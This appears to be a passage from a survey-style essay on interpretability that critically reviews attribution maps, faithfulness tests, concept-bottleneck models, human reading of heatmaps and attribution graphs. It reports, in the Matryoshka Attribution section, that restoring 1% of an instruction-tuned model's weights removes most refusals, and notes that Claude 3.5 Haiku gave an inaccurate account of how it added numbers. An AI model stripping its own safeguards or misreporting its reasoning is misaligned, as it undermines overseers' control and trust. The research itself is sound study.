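AttriCoT does not measure what would happen if the model reasoned again without the deleted unit. In the pens example, deleting "3 boxes of 4 pens" leaves "Ann starts with 12 pens" in place, so "That leaves 10" may stay just as likely, and the deleted phrase could score close to zero. If the model answered the shortened question from the beginning, it could not work out the 12. An auditor who wants to know whether a piece of information changed a decision has to remove it and have the model write a new answer, several times if the answers vary at random.

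The scores do show patterns in how written steps depend on one another. The question generally influenced the first steps strongly and later ones less, though its influence rose again in the middle or later part of the chain. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models were checking their answers against the question, but say they still need to confirm this. They take no position on whether the written steps reflect the model's hidden computation. A step can score high because later sentences repeat its wording, even if the model would have reached the same answer without it.

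## Attribution scores checked against measured effects

Much of the evidence for the methods described so far comes from deletion tests, which remove tokens in order of rank, and insertion tests, which restore them to an empty text in the same order. Researchers usually plot the output after each step and summarise the curve by the area under it. A good ranking makes the deletion curve fall early and the insertion curve rise early.

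Deleting words produces text of a kind that is rare in a model's training data. For example, deleting "waste" from "what a waste of time" leaves "what a of time". A ranking can therefore score well by picking the words whose removal breaks the grammar. Comparing a map with random deletions only partly corrects for this, because removing some words disrupts the sentence more than removing others.

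### Natural text instead of holes

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how unusual such texts are for a model. They tested a general instruction-following version of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, and a version they had fine-tuned to classify texts. They changed 10% to 50% of the tokens in film-review sentences, starting with the top-ranked ones, and counted a text as unusual if the model gave it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the share of unusual texts, with ranges covering three attribution methods.

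| Change to the top-ranked tokens | Unusual to the general version | Unusual to the fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 20–81% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 93–99% | 0–0.5% |
| Hidden from the model's attention | 63–81% | 0–0.1% |
| Rewritten by another language model | 1–11% | 0.4–2.0% |

The last row shows their proposed fix. They trained three language models as editors, which fill in masked tokens so that the sentence reads naturally but should get a different label. The test masks the 10% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and has an editor fill them in. If the classifier's label does not change, the test masks 20%, and so on up to 50%. The attribution method that needs the fewest changes ranks best.

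For the general version, the three editors gave similar rankings of the attribution methods, while deletion, masking and hiding gave rankings that agreed with few others. For the fine-tuned version, every kind of change gave a similar ranking, so gaps in the input seem to matter less there. Most people now use general models, so the result for the general version is more important.

Some popular methods did no better than random choice. On film-review sentences, choosing tokens by the size of the gradient flipped the fine-tuned classifier after 32% to 36% of the tokens, on average, while random choice, Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP all needed 44% to 46%. Integrated Gradients may have done worse because the set-up used only five points along the path instead of the usual 20 or more. For the general version, the best method on these sentences needed about 41%, and no method consistently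 beat random choice on news topics. Texts that never flipped counted as 50%, which makes all the methods look more alike.

The repair also changes what the test measures. The test now finds positions where a rewrite can change the label, which are not always the positions of the words that produced the original label. For example, an editor that can replace "really" in "the film was really good" can write "not" and flip the label, even if "really" had hardly affected the original answer.

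### Metrics that reward long highlights

Soft perturbation, another attempt to avoid holes in the text, removes words at random with probabilities based on their scores. A word with a score of 0.9, for example, has a 90% chance of staying. One metric measures how well the remaining words preserve the output. A second reverses the probabilities, so that high-scoring words are more likely to be removed, and measures how much the output changes.

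Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that these metrics favour maps with high scores throughout. Suppose one map of a ten-word review gives 0.9 to "gorgeous" and 0.1 to every other word, so the metric keeps 1.8 words on average. A second map gives 0.8 to every word. This doesn't show which words matter, but it will probably preserve the output better because the metric keeps eight words on average.

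The same thing happened in their experiment with Llama on long film reviews. Random scores kept 80 words on average and Integrated Gradients kept 18. On the first metric, random scores got 0.132, ahead of the best of the six established methods at 0.089.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising every score to a power α, which they choose separately for each map so that the average equals a target π:

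(1/m) Σ sᵢ^α = π

Here sᵢ is the score of word i and m is the number of words. In the example, a target of 0.18 leaves the first map unchanged and lowers every score in the second to 0.18, so an average of 1.8 words are kept with either map. With this correction, random scores came last on the first metric for both models tested. On the second metric, they still tied with Integrated Gradients and beat plain gradients on one of the models. The established methods mostly beat random scores only when π was above 0.5.

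Soft perturbation still leaves gaps in the text, because each trial replaces the removed words' embeddings with zeros. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the result may not resemble natural text, and one of their figures suggests that it doesn't. On a set of yes-or-no questions, partly blanked prompts changed one model's output more than 1.5 times as much as completely blank prompts. They also introduce an attribution method, which has the best average on the second metric but not on the first.

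### Edits inside the model

Researchers can also test attribution scores for a model's internal parts by changing an activation and letting the rest of the computation continue. Ablation sets the activation to zero, steering adds a chosen amount to it, and patching replaces it with the value it had when the same model read a different text. All three methods measure an effect directly, but they can put the model into a state that no text would produce.

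Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tried this on GPT-2 Small with sentences from film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations at one layer as a sum of directions, called features, most of which are inactive on any given text. Theirs had 32,768 features. The experiment does not depend on the concept labels that researchers often give features.

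One study trained two classifiers, a linear one and a small neural network, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the features at its last token. It then used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input to divide each classifier's output among the features. To measure effects, it steered 116 of the features in GPT-2 and recorded how much more the model favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

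For the linear classifier, the three methods are algebraically identical. For the neural network, they agreed with one another, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80, but agreed much less with the measured effects.

| Scores | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, all three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear classifier, plain weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
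| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network, Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network, gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is no evidence that the methods are right. This is fair, because the three methods explained the same classifier from the same baseline with related formulas and could easily share an error.

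The failure to predict direction is less informative than it looks because the study averaged each feature's scores over many sentences. In the linear classifier, a feature's score for one sentence is its weight times the difference between its activation and its average activation in 100 background sentences. Averaging these scores over 2,000 other sentences from the same dataset leaves the weight times the difference between two sample averages, which should be close to zero, with a sign that depends mostly on chance. The weights alone keep their signs and predicted direction much better. Scores for single sentences avoid the averaging, but their correlation with direction, counting only active features, was still only 0.14 for the linear classifier and 0.09 for the neural network.

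The scores also explain the classifiers, while the measured effects are on GPT-2. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this setup to test explanations against the model that people care about. But a feature may help a classifier recognise praise even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose the next word. A low correlation can therefore come from a poor attribution method or from a classifier that uses different features than GPT-2 does.

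Another test used 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. The pairs were made by either deleting the only sentiment word from a sentence or adding a clause with clear sentiment to the end of a neutral one. The test measured how well attribution scores identified the features whose activations had changed. AUROC is the chance that a changed feature ranks above an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for added clauses and 0.520 for deleted words, although GPT-2's preference between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions.

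Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, so no single change is large enough to detect. The position of the edit may also be responsible, because they read the features at the last token. When they add a clause, that token is part of it, but a deleted word will often have been earlier in the sentence. All these results come from one small model, one layer and one task.

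A feature can also be associated with an outcome without giving researchers control over that outcome. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave Qwen 2.5 7B descriptions of patients and checked whether it recognised those who needed urgent care. They found 3,695 features associated with such cases. When they set the 20 most strongly associated features to their average level in correctly detected cases, the model's verdict did not change in any of the 144 urgent cases. Their autoencoder was weak, since they trained it on only the study's 400 cases and an average of 1,455 features were active at a time. Changing 20 features may also have been too little to affect the verdict.

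### When contribution and effect differ

Attribution and intervention can disagree even when both are correct. Suppose a network has three components, e, a and b, and its output is a + b. The component e has the value 1, and the others depend on it:

a = 3e  b = (5 − a) × e

So a is 3, b is 2 and the output is 5.

| Component | Amount it adds to the output | Fall in the output when it is set to zero |
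|---|---|---|
| e | 0 | 5 |
| a | 3 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 2 |

Setting a to zero makes b rise from 2 to 5, so the output stays the same. Setting e to zero removes both a and b. The two columns rank the components in opposite orders because one measures how much each component adds to the output and the other measures how much the output falls when that component is set to zero.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared attribution scores with measured effects in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and help train it. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of its final activations, which are the sum of its components' outputs and a starting term. The score therefore splits exactly into one contribution per component, plus contributions from the starting term and a constant. The two models tested, Skywork and ArmoRM, each have 64 components, with an attention block and an MLP block (a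 small feed-forward network) in each of 32 layers. To measure effects, Nadaf replaced each component's activations for a preferred answer with its activations for a rejected one and recorded the change in the model's score.

The mean rank correlation between the size of a component's contribution and the size of its effect was −0.256 on Skywork and −0.027 on ArmoRM. In one Skywork example, the largest contribution was 5.6 points, from the last MLP block, but the largest effect was 30.3 points, from the first. Nadaf attributes the difference to redundancy, because other parts of the network can make up for a missing late component but not for a missing early one.

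This explanation can't cover the last MLP block, because no component comes after it to compensate. If the 5.6 points are the block's contribution to the preferred answer alone, a simpler explanation may be that the block contributes about as much to the rejected answer, so swapping the two changes little. If they are instead the difference between its contributions to the two answers, the swap should have changed the score by a similar amount, apart from the effect of a final rescaling step.

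The effect of 30.3 points is also suspiciously large, because the average gap between preferred and rejected answers on that part of the data was 6.4 points. Early layers carry information about word order, so inserting another answer's activations probably scrambled the model's representation of the text instead of just making the answer worse. Nadaf's software includes a tool that flags patched activations unlike those from normal text.

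This comparison used only one pair of answers each for helpfulness, correctness and safety, while the rest of the study used about 695 pairs per model. The six correlations ranged from −0.445 to 0.125. They show that a contribution can be a poor guide to an effect, but they are too few to establish how often that happens or that the relationship is usually negative.

### Training the ranking on the interventions

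A method meant to predict the results of interventions can learn from those results directly. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) gives each internal component a score that starts at zero. At each training step, the method draws a random number k, uses the scores to choose roughly the top k components, and shifts the rest towards the values they would have on a different text. It then adjusts the scores so that the model is more likely to keep its original answer. Because k varies, the result is a single ranking in which each larger set of top components contains the smaller ones.

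Intervening on each component separately is slow and can miss the effects of components acting together. Gradients are faster to compute but only approximate the effects of interventions. Matryoshka Attribution uses gradients to train its scores on interventions that involve many components at once. Arora and colleagues prove that after a single step of basic training, these scores are, on average, a form of Integrated Gradients. Further training can correct them. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem does not cover Matryoshka Attribution, because the method's scores do not have to add up to the output.

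On a public benchmark for finding the components behind a behaviour, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked components, measures how strongly the model still prefers the right answer to an alternative, and averages the results over sets of different sizes. Matching the full model at every size would give a score of about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the reduced models preferred the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, which is different from reproducing its behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit. They add a second measure based on how often small sets of components still give the right answer, and Integrated Gradients sometimes scores slightly better than their method on it.

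They also applied the method to a model's weights. When they restored 1% of the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before instruction training, a score for compliance with harmful requests rose from 2.6 to 84.0, while the score on a maths test fell only from 81.0 to 79.5. Restoring those weights is therefore enough to remove most refusals, but changing other weights may also be enough. Other methods in the same comparison removed most refusals by changing more than a quarter of the weights.

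### A model built for testable attributions

Guide Labs, a company that develops interpretable models, argues that the model itself has to change. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that fills in masked text one block at a time. The team includes Julius Adebayo, who led the randomisation tests of saliency maps. All the results in the paper come from the company's tests of its own product.

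Madsen and colleagues call an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions for a stated set of interventions. The first is agreement, which means that the scores predict the measured effects within a stated tolerance:

|measured change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The Shapley map of "not good" gives "good" a score of 0, so it fails this condition for any tolerance below 2. The second condition, validity, requires that the interventions put the model only into states that its training covered. Deleting words from an ordinary model's input usually violates this requirement. The definition is useful because anyone who calls a map faithful must then specify the interventions and the permitted error.

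Steerling was trained to reconstruct texts in which random tokens had been masked, so a mask token can represent missing input, and partly masked texts resemble its training data. However, Guide Labs computes the model's input maps using Integrated Gradients, with the mask as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual token are states the model was trained on, although the paper describes the whole path that way. In training, each position held either a mask or an actual token, never a blend of the two. Masking a token and rerunning the model would meet the validity condition better.

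For concepts, the model has an extra module just before its output. The module splits the final activations h into three parts. The first, k, is a weighted sum of directions for more than 33,000 labelled concepts, such as a topic or a tone. The second, u, is a similar sum for a much larger number of unlabelled concepts that the model learned by itself. The residual, ε, is whatever is left. Each possible next token y has a list of output weights W_y, and its score splits in the same way:

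score of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

The split is exact, and nothing after the module can compensate for a change the way component b did in the toy network, so changing one concept's activation while holding everything else fixed changes the score by exactly the predicted amount. But the residual is defined as h − k − u, so the three parts add up to h even if the labelled concepts explain almost nothing. Training therefore penalises errors in detecting the labelled concepts and randomly drops the residual so that the model can't rely on it.

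The sum is also not exact for everything Guide Labs calls steering. To make the model write more about a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's direction at several earlier layers as well, and the sum does not predict how the later layers will respond.

### What the unlabelled part contains

Guide Labs measures how much of a prediction goes through the concept module, but its measure counts labelled and unlabelled concepts together. Suppose the score of "Paris" is 8, with 4 points from labelled concepts, 3 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the residual. The measure is 7/8, or 87.5%. It would be the same if 0.5 points came from labelled concepts and 6.5 from unlabelled ones. A high value shows that the residual is small, but an auditor who wants an explanation in words needs to know the share that comes from labelled concepts.

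A concept labelled "sports" might also carry information about gender, as Madsen and colleagues point out. Its numerical contribution would still be correct, but its label would be incomplete. The unlabelled part might also contain a copy of what a labelled concept represents, so that switching off the labelled concept leaves the copy active. Training discourages such copies, but only by penalising linear correlation between the labelled and unlabelled parts.

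Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe this as a general problem for models that combine concepts with a residual, because editing a concept often leaves the residual unchanged. Their model learns how the concepts and the residual vary together, so that an edit to one also updates the other. They report that it predicts better than competing designs on tasks where the labelled concepts are incomplete, and that edits still work.

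Steerling's concept module takes up about 4% of the parameters, and Guide Labs expects that share to fall below 1% in the largest models. The module also appears to reduce performance only modestly. Steerling's average benchmark result is within about 10% of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, but this comparison doesn't separate the module's effect from the effect of less training. Better evidence comes from smaller models that Guide Labs trained with and without the module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The models with the module performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with scale.

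Basu and colleagues tested Steerling independently in March 2026, before Guide Labs published its paper, using the same patient descriptions as for Qwen. Steerling had missed 85 of the 132 urgent cases written by doctors. The most successful edit to urgency-related concepts, oddly, switched them off. It corrected 17 of the misses but spoiled 25 of the 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also found that almost all concept activations were close to zero, and they suggest that the model's answers depend mostly on other pathways.

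That may be right, but the test is weak evidence for it. Across all 400 cases, Steerling flagged 35% of the urgent ones and 30% of the harmless ones, so it could barely do the task before anyone edited it. Its original answers were also randomly sampled, and because the model performed so close to chance, running it again could change many verdicts even without an edit. A direct test of agreement would use a task that the model does well and compare each concept's stated contribution with the change in the score when someone edits that concept.

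## What people infer from highlighted words

Even if a map's scores match measured effects, someone still has to interpret it. Suppose a model that screens job applications is given "Helen managed a team of twelve" and recommends an interview, and the map highlights "Helen". The model may have responded to that particular name, perhaps because several successful applicants in its training data shared it. It may have used the name as a sign that the applicant is a woman. Or it may have used the word only as the subject of "managed", to work out who led the team. The heatmap could look the same in all three cases, because it shows which word was influential but not what information the model used from it. Someone investigating sex discrimination needs to know which case it is.

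### What readers add

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that readers fill this gap themselves, often without noticing. They draw on research into how people explain one another's behaviour. In their main example, debris covers the camera of a self-driving car, so the car misreads a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. It drives at 50, hits a bump it could not detect and crashes into a wall. A full explanation includes the information the car acted on (a limit of 50), what shaped that information (the sign and the debris), and anything that affected the outcome without being detected (the bump). It also includes a comparison, such as what would have happened with a clean camera.

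A text heatmap shows only which words influenced the model, not what the model took them to represent or which changes to them would have mattered. For instance, suppose a classifier rates "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and the heatmap highlights "Mexican". One reader may assume that the model treated the word as a reference to a country, so the relevant change would be to "Indian". Another may assume that it treated the word as a type of food, so the relevant change would be to "fish". A reader who sees "she" highlighted may also conclude that the model used gender, when it only used the pronoun to identify the person under discussion. That reader will make wrong predictions about sentences in which "she" refers to someone else.

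According to Jacovi and colleagues, people fill in the missing parts by imagining how they would have reasoned in the model's place. This is a conceptual analysis, not an experiment, and it assumes that readers see the model as able to hold a picture of the world. It also sets a lenient standard, under which an explanation succeeds if the reader's idea of the model stays consistent with any further behaviour they observe. Faithfulness helps but isn't required. For example, an employer who only ever saw applications from people called Helen could hold any of the three theories indefinitely.

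They recommend that explanations state the missing parts and that readers test their guesses on the model. The second suggestion is more practical, because whoever computes a map seldom knows what the model represented. If the map highlights "Helen", a reader could replace it with "Laura" and then with "Henry". If only "Henry" changes the model's recommendation, gender becomes a more likely explanation than the particular name, though the reader would need to try a few more names to rule out coincidence.

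A map can also fail to show which outputs are being compared. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that a map for an image of a husky might explain why the model chose "husky" and not "shih-tzu", or why it identified a dog at all. Fur texture might explain the first but not the second. They propose testing a map against what it is meant to explain. For husky against shih-tzu, this means hiding the highlighted pixels and measuring the gap between the two probabilities.

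### Reading importance from colour

Readers can also misjudge the scores themselves. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people sentences with words shaded in red and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one of the words had been to the model. The shades were random in the first two of the three studies. Properties of the word or sentence other than colour also affected the ratings.

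| Study | People | Ratings | Scores behind the colours | What else affected the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reviews, sentiment | 50 | 7,500 | Random | Word length, sentence length, time in the study, strength of sentiment, rank within the sentence |
| German sentences, fact checking | 25 | 3,750 | Random | Word length, sentence length, time in the study, word position, capital letters, grammatical role |
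| English reviews, sentiment | 60 | 3,000 with the ordinary heatmap | Integrated Gradients | Word length, word frequency, rank within the sentence |

In the first study, colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people did use the map. But word length also affected the ratings in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that they rose because a longer word fills a larger coloured area.

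People rated a word lower when other words in the sentence were darker. This effect of rank is not clearly a mistake. Attribution scores have no natural scale, so comparing words within a sentence may be a sensible way to read them.

More worryingly, strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings than their colour alone would explain. Schuff and colleagues think people were partly answering the easier question of how important the word would be to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they did not see why it would matter. This supports the idea that readers project their own reasoning onto a model, although it concerns the size of a score, not the meaning of a word. The sentiment effect did not appear in the study with Integrated Gradients, and the German study did not test for it.

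The third study also tried two other displays. Replacing the colours with a bar for each word removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to cancel the distortions found in the first study removed the drift in ratings over time but introduced a different distortion from word length. Most of the other distortions remained with both displays.

### Maps that match people's own choices

If readers judge importance partly by their own opinions, their approval of a map is weak evidence that it is faithful. Basu and Chakraborty tested this using sentence pairs for which people had marked the words that justify the correct answer. For each example, they measured plausibility as the overlap between the map's top words and the words people had marked. They then compared this overlap with the map's win rate against random words.

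The six correlations for attention and gradient maps of GPT-2, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B ranged from −0.018 to 0.033, and none was statistically significant. Each was calculated from 351 to 493 examples, so it is uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. That is precise enough to rule out a strong relationship in these tests.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are independent of each other, which is a broad claim to base on one dataset. GPT-2 was also a poor test case. Across three prompts, it answered only 31% to 34% of the sentence pairs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. We have little reason to expect such a model to rely on the words that people consider relevant. The correlation might be higher for models that do the task well.

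Some researchers still treat approval as evidence of faithfulness. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) surveyed students, researchers and software professionals about FeatureSHAP, a tool that highlights influential parts of a prompt. They rated it moderately favourably, and some said the highlights helped them check whether the generated code covered the requirements. The paper infers from these responses that FeatureSHAP's scores "accurately reflect the model's decision process", an inference that Jacovi and Goldberg warned against.

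### Turning a map into prose

An explanation can also state in prose the meaning that highlights leave out. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare highlighted words with written reasons as explanations of why a system had marked product reviews as genuine or fake. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (prose much better), the average was 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 0.83 for mental effort. One participant wanted "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". A few liked the highlights because they were quick to read.

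However, the prose gave a language model's own judgment of each review rather than a translation of the highlights. Naveed and colleagues interviewed ten people about what makes a review look fake, such as contradictions or a promotional tone, and then prompted the model to judge each review and justify its verdict with cues of this kind. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". One explanation gave as a reason that the reviewer had bought the product both as a Christmas gift for a daughter and as a birthday gift for a son. That may be a reason for suspicion, but the study provides no evidence that the original classifier used it.

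Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that they measured how people perceived the explanations, not whether the explanations were faithful. Their result therefore shows only that people prefer and have more trust in explanations designed to match their own reasoning.

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, try to make written explanations match heatmaps more closely. Their web tool, ELIA, computes heatmaps for OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, receives an image of the heatmap and a summary of the highest scores, writes an explanation, and splits it into separate claims. ELIA's software checks claims about scores against the data, and Qwen judges whether more interpretive claims are plausible.

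ELIA verified 59 of 68 claims (86.8%) about basic saliency maps, 56 of 61 (91.8%) about Integrated Gradients maps and 66 of 75 (88.0%) about maps made by hiding tokens. These rates measure how well Qwen's descriptions match the maps, but not how accurately the maps reflect the model. If someone shuffled the scores before Qwen described them, the software could verify claims about the shuffled map just as easily.

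Claims that go beyond the map can also pass the check. In an example about the capital of France, Qwen wrote that "of" had considerable influence, especially in connecting "capital" to "France", and that this ensured the correct answer, "Paris". ELIA marked the claim as verified because the average score of "of" was 0.15, above a threshold of 0.08. That score supports only the statement that "of" had considerable influence. Qwen added the rest, as a human reader might, and the label "verified" makes the addition harder to notice.

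Eidt and Feldhus also tested ELIA on 18 computer science students. Novices answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, and the students with the most experience of language models answered all of them correctly. Eidt and Feldhus take the small gap as a sign that the prose helped novices. But every student saw the prose, so the study can't show whether it helped or the questions were just easy. The students' median rating for the heatmap's ease of use was 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study.

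### Highlights as a guide to where to look

A highlight can be useful without explaining anything if it directs a reader to the right place. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier trained on photographs where wolves appeared in snow and huskies did not. People rightly trusted the classifier less after seeing explanations of its predictions.

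In one study, 64 people predicted whether an image classifier would recognise a cat or a horse in new photographs. Those who saw saliency maps for similar photographs were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who did not, a small gain on a yes-or-no question. The maps led people to notice the highlighted features, but the study could not establish whether they also distracted people from other features.

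More recent studies of text and code often use highlights that are not attribution maps. *XSearch* (2026), which presents a code search tool, found that developers chose more accurately between similar pieces of code when the tool highlighted parts of their query and the matching code. Readers who tried the annotation tool in *TractorBeam* (2026) reported that its highlights guided their reading and drew their attention to passages they had missed. In both cases, users could judge the highlighted passage for themselves, whether or not it had influenced a model.

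Highlights can also make people less critical. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students judged whether language models had answered maths and reading questions correctly. One group saw answers in which the model had highlighted the key facts, and the other saw the same answers without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers that students accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
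| Wrong answers that students rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights saved time but made students more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 28% to 45%, so highlights are harmful for someone whose job is to find errors, however accurate the model is. At these acceptance rates, highlights improve a reader's overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Results varied widely between students, so these figures are rough. Even meaningless highlights may have a similar effect. Alqaraawi and colleagues report a study by Lai and Tan in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions about deceptive reviews, even when the words were chosen at random.

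The type of help people get seems to affect how well they catch errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared retrieved passages with explanations written by a language model as aids for checking AI-generated answers against a document. Both made checking faster, but the explanations led people to rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. The passages were a better compromise between speed and accuracy for simple checks, while reading the whole document may be more accurate for complex ones. Readers can check an answer against a retrieved passage, but a highlighted "Helen" only gives an auditor a word to try changing.

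## Attribution graphs: tracing an answer through named internal features

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A token map of this answer might highlight "Dallas" and "capital", but it would not show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or had just memorised "Austin" as the ending for sentences like this one. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" would not show this either, because a model that works in two steps and a model that had memorised enough endings would both answer "Sacramento".

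Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step inside the model. They drew an attribution graph in which the nodes are internal features that people have named, and the arrows are estimated influences between them. Two of its paths meet at features that promote the word "Austin":

"Dallas" → Texas → say "Austin"

"capital" → say a capital → say "Austin"

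To test the graph, they suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals.

The researchers then traced the Oakland sentence and found California features where the Texas ones had been. In the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the text still contained "Dallas". If the model had only memorised a link between "Dallas" and "Austin", swapping the state features should not have produced the other state's capital. Swaps that inserted places other than US states needed a stronger intervention.

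The swap does not show how much the Texas features contributed to the original answer. The graph also contains direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses this shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### How researchers build the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method. Single neurons in a language model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately, often respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers from features that are mostly inactive:

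aˡ = JumpReLU(Wˡxˡ)

ŷˡ = Σ Vᵏˡaᵏ, summed over layers k up to l

Here xˡ is the list of activations that layer l reads, and W and V are learned weights. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, so aˡ is nonzero only for active features. The reconstruction ŷˡ uses features from layer l and all earlier layers. Training reduces the difference between ŷˡ and the true output and penalizes using many features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

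Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. On a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original for half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

To study one prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce, and freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then matches the original model's activations and output exactly on that prompt. This match is guaranteed however little the features explain, as with the residual in Steerling-8B.

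With attention and a few other parts frozen, one feature's direct influence on another becomes a simple product:

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

The first factor is the activation of the source feature s, and the second is the total strength of the direct routes from s to the target t. Their product is gradient times input again, applied between two internal features instead of between a token and the output. The arrows into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. In an invented example, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 4 points from Texas, 3 from the features for naming a capital, 1 directly from "Dallas" and 2 from error nodes, which would leave a fifth of its input unexplained.

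Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the arrows and add up the influence along paths of every length, as CAGE does. They keep the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

People then label the remaining features by reading passages in which each one is active and looking at the words it promotes. They also group features that seem to serve the same function. In a graph about completing an acronym, for example, three features responded to "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers merged them because only the initial D mattered there. They tried several automatic grouping methods, but none was good enough.

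The last step is to intervene in the original model, because the graph describes a replacement model. The researchers often set a group of features to the negative of their normal values and record the effect on other features and the output. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before seeing these results, which limits how far they could fit their interpretation to the results. But the tests are coarse, because they usually change several features together, and the researchers generally try a range of layers and report the one with the largest effect. Some of the agreement with the graph is also automatic, because the procedure holds the earlier layers at values that guarantee the predicted effect there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

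In a broader check, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of removing the first feature. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but much worse after many layers, so a graph is more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

When asked for 36 + 59, Haiku answers 95. In the graph, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another uses only the last digits to determine that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together, the two paths produce the answer 95.

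When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 to find the last digit. But in the graph the tens digit comes from the rough estimate rather than a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. A fluent description of a method is therefore weak evidence that the model used it.

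The interventions mostly fit the two-path account. Suppressing the features for the last digit of 36 made the model answer 98, which has the last digit of 9 + 9 and the right tens digit. But suppressing the features for the last digit of 59 gave 91, where the same logic predicts 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

Better evidence for the label "6 + 9" comes from text with no visible sum. The same feature was active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year of publication. Counting 36 volumes on from 1959 gives 1995, the year the model predicted. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the label is correct.

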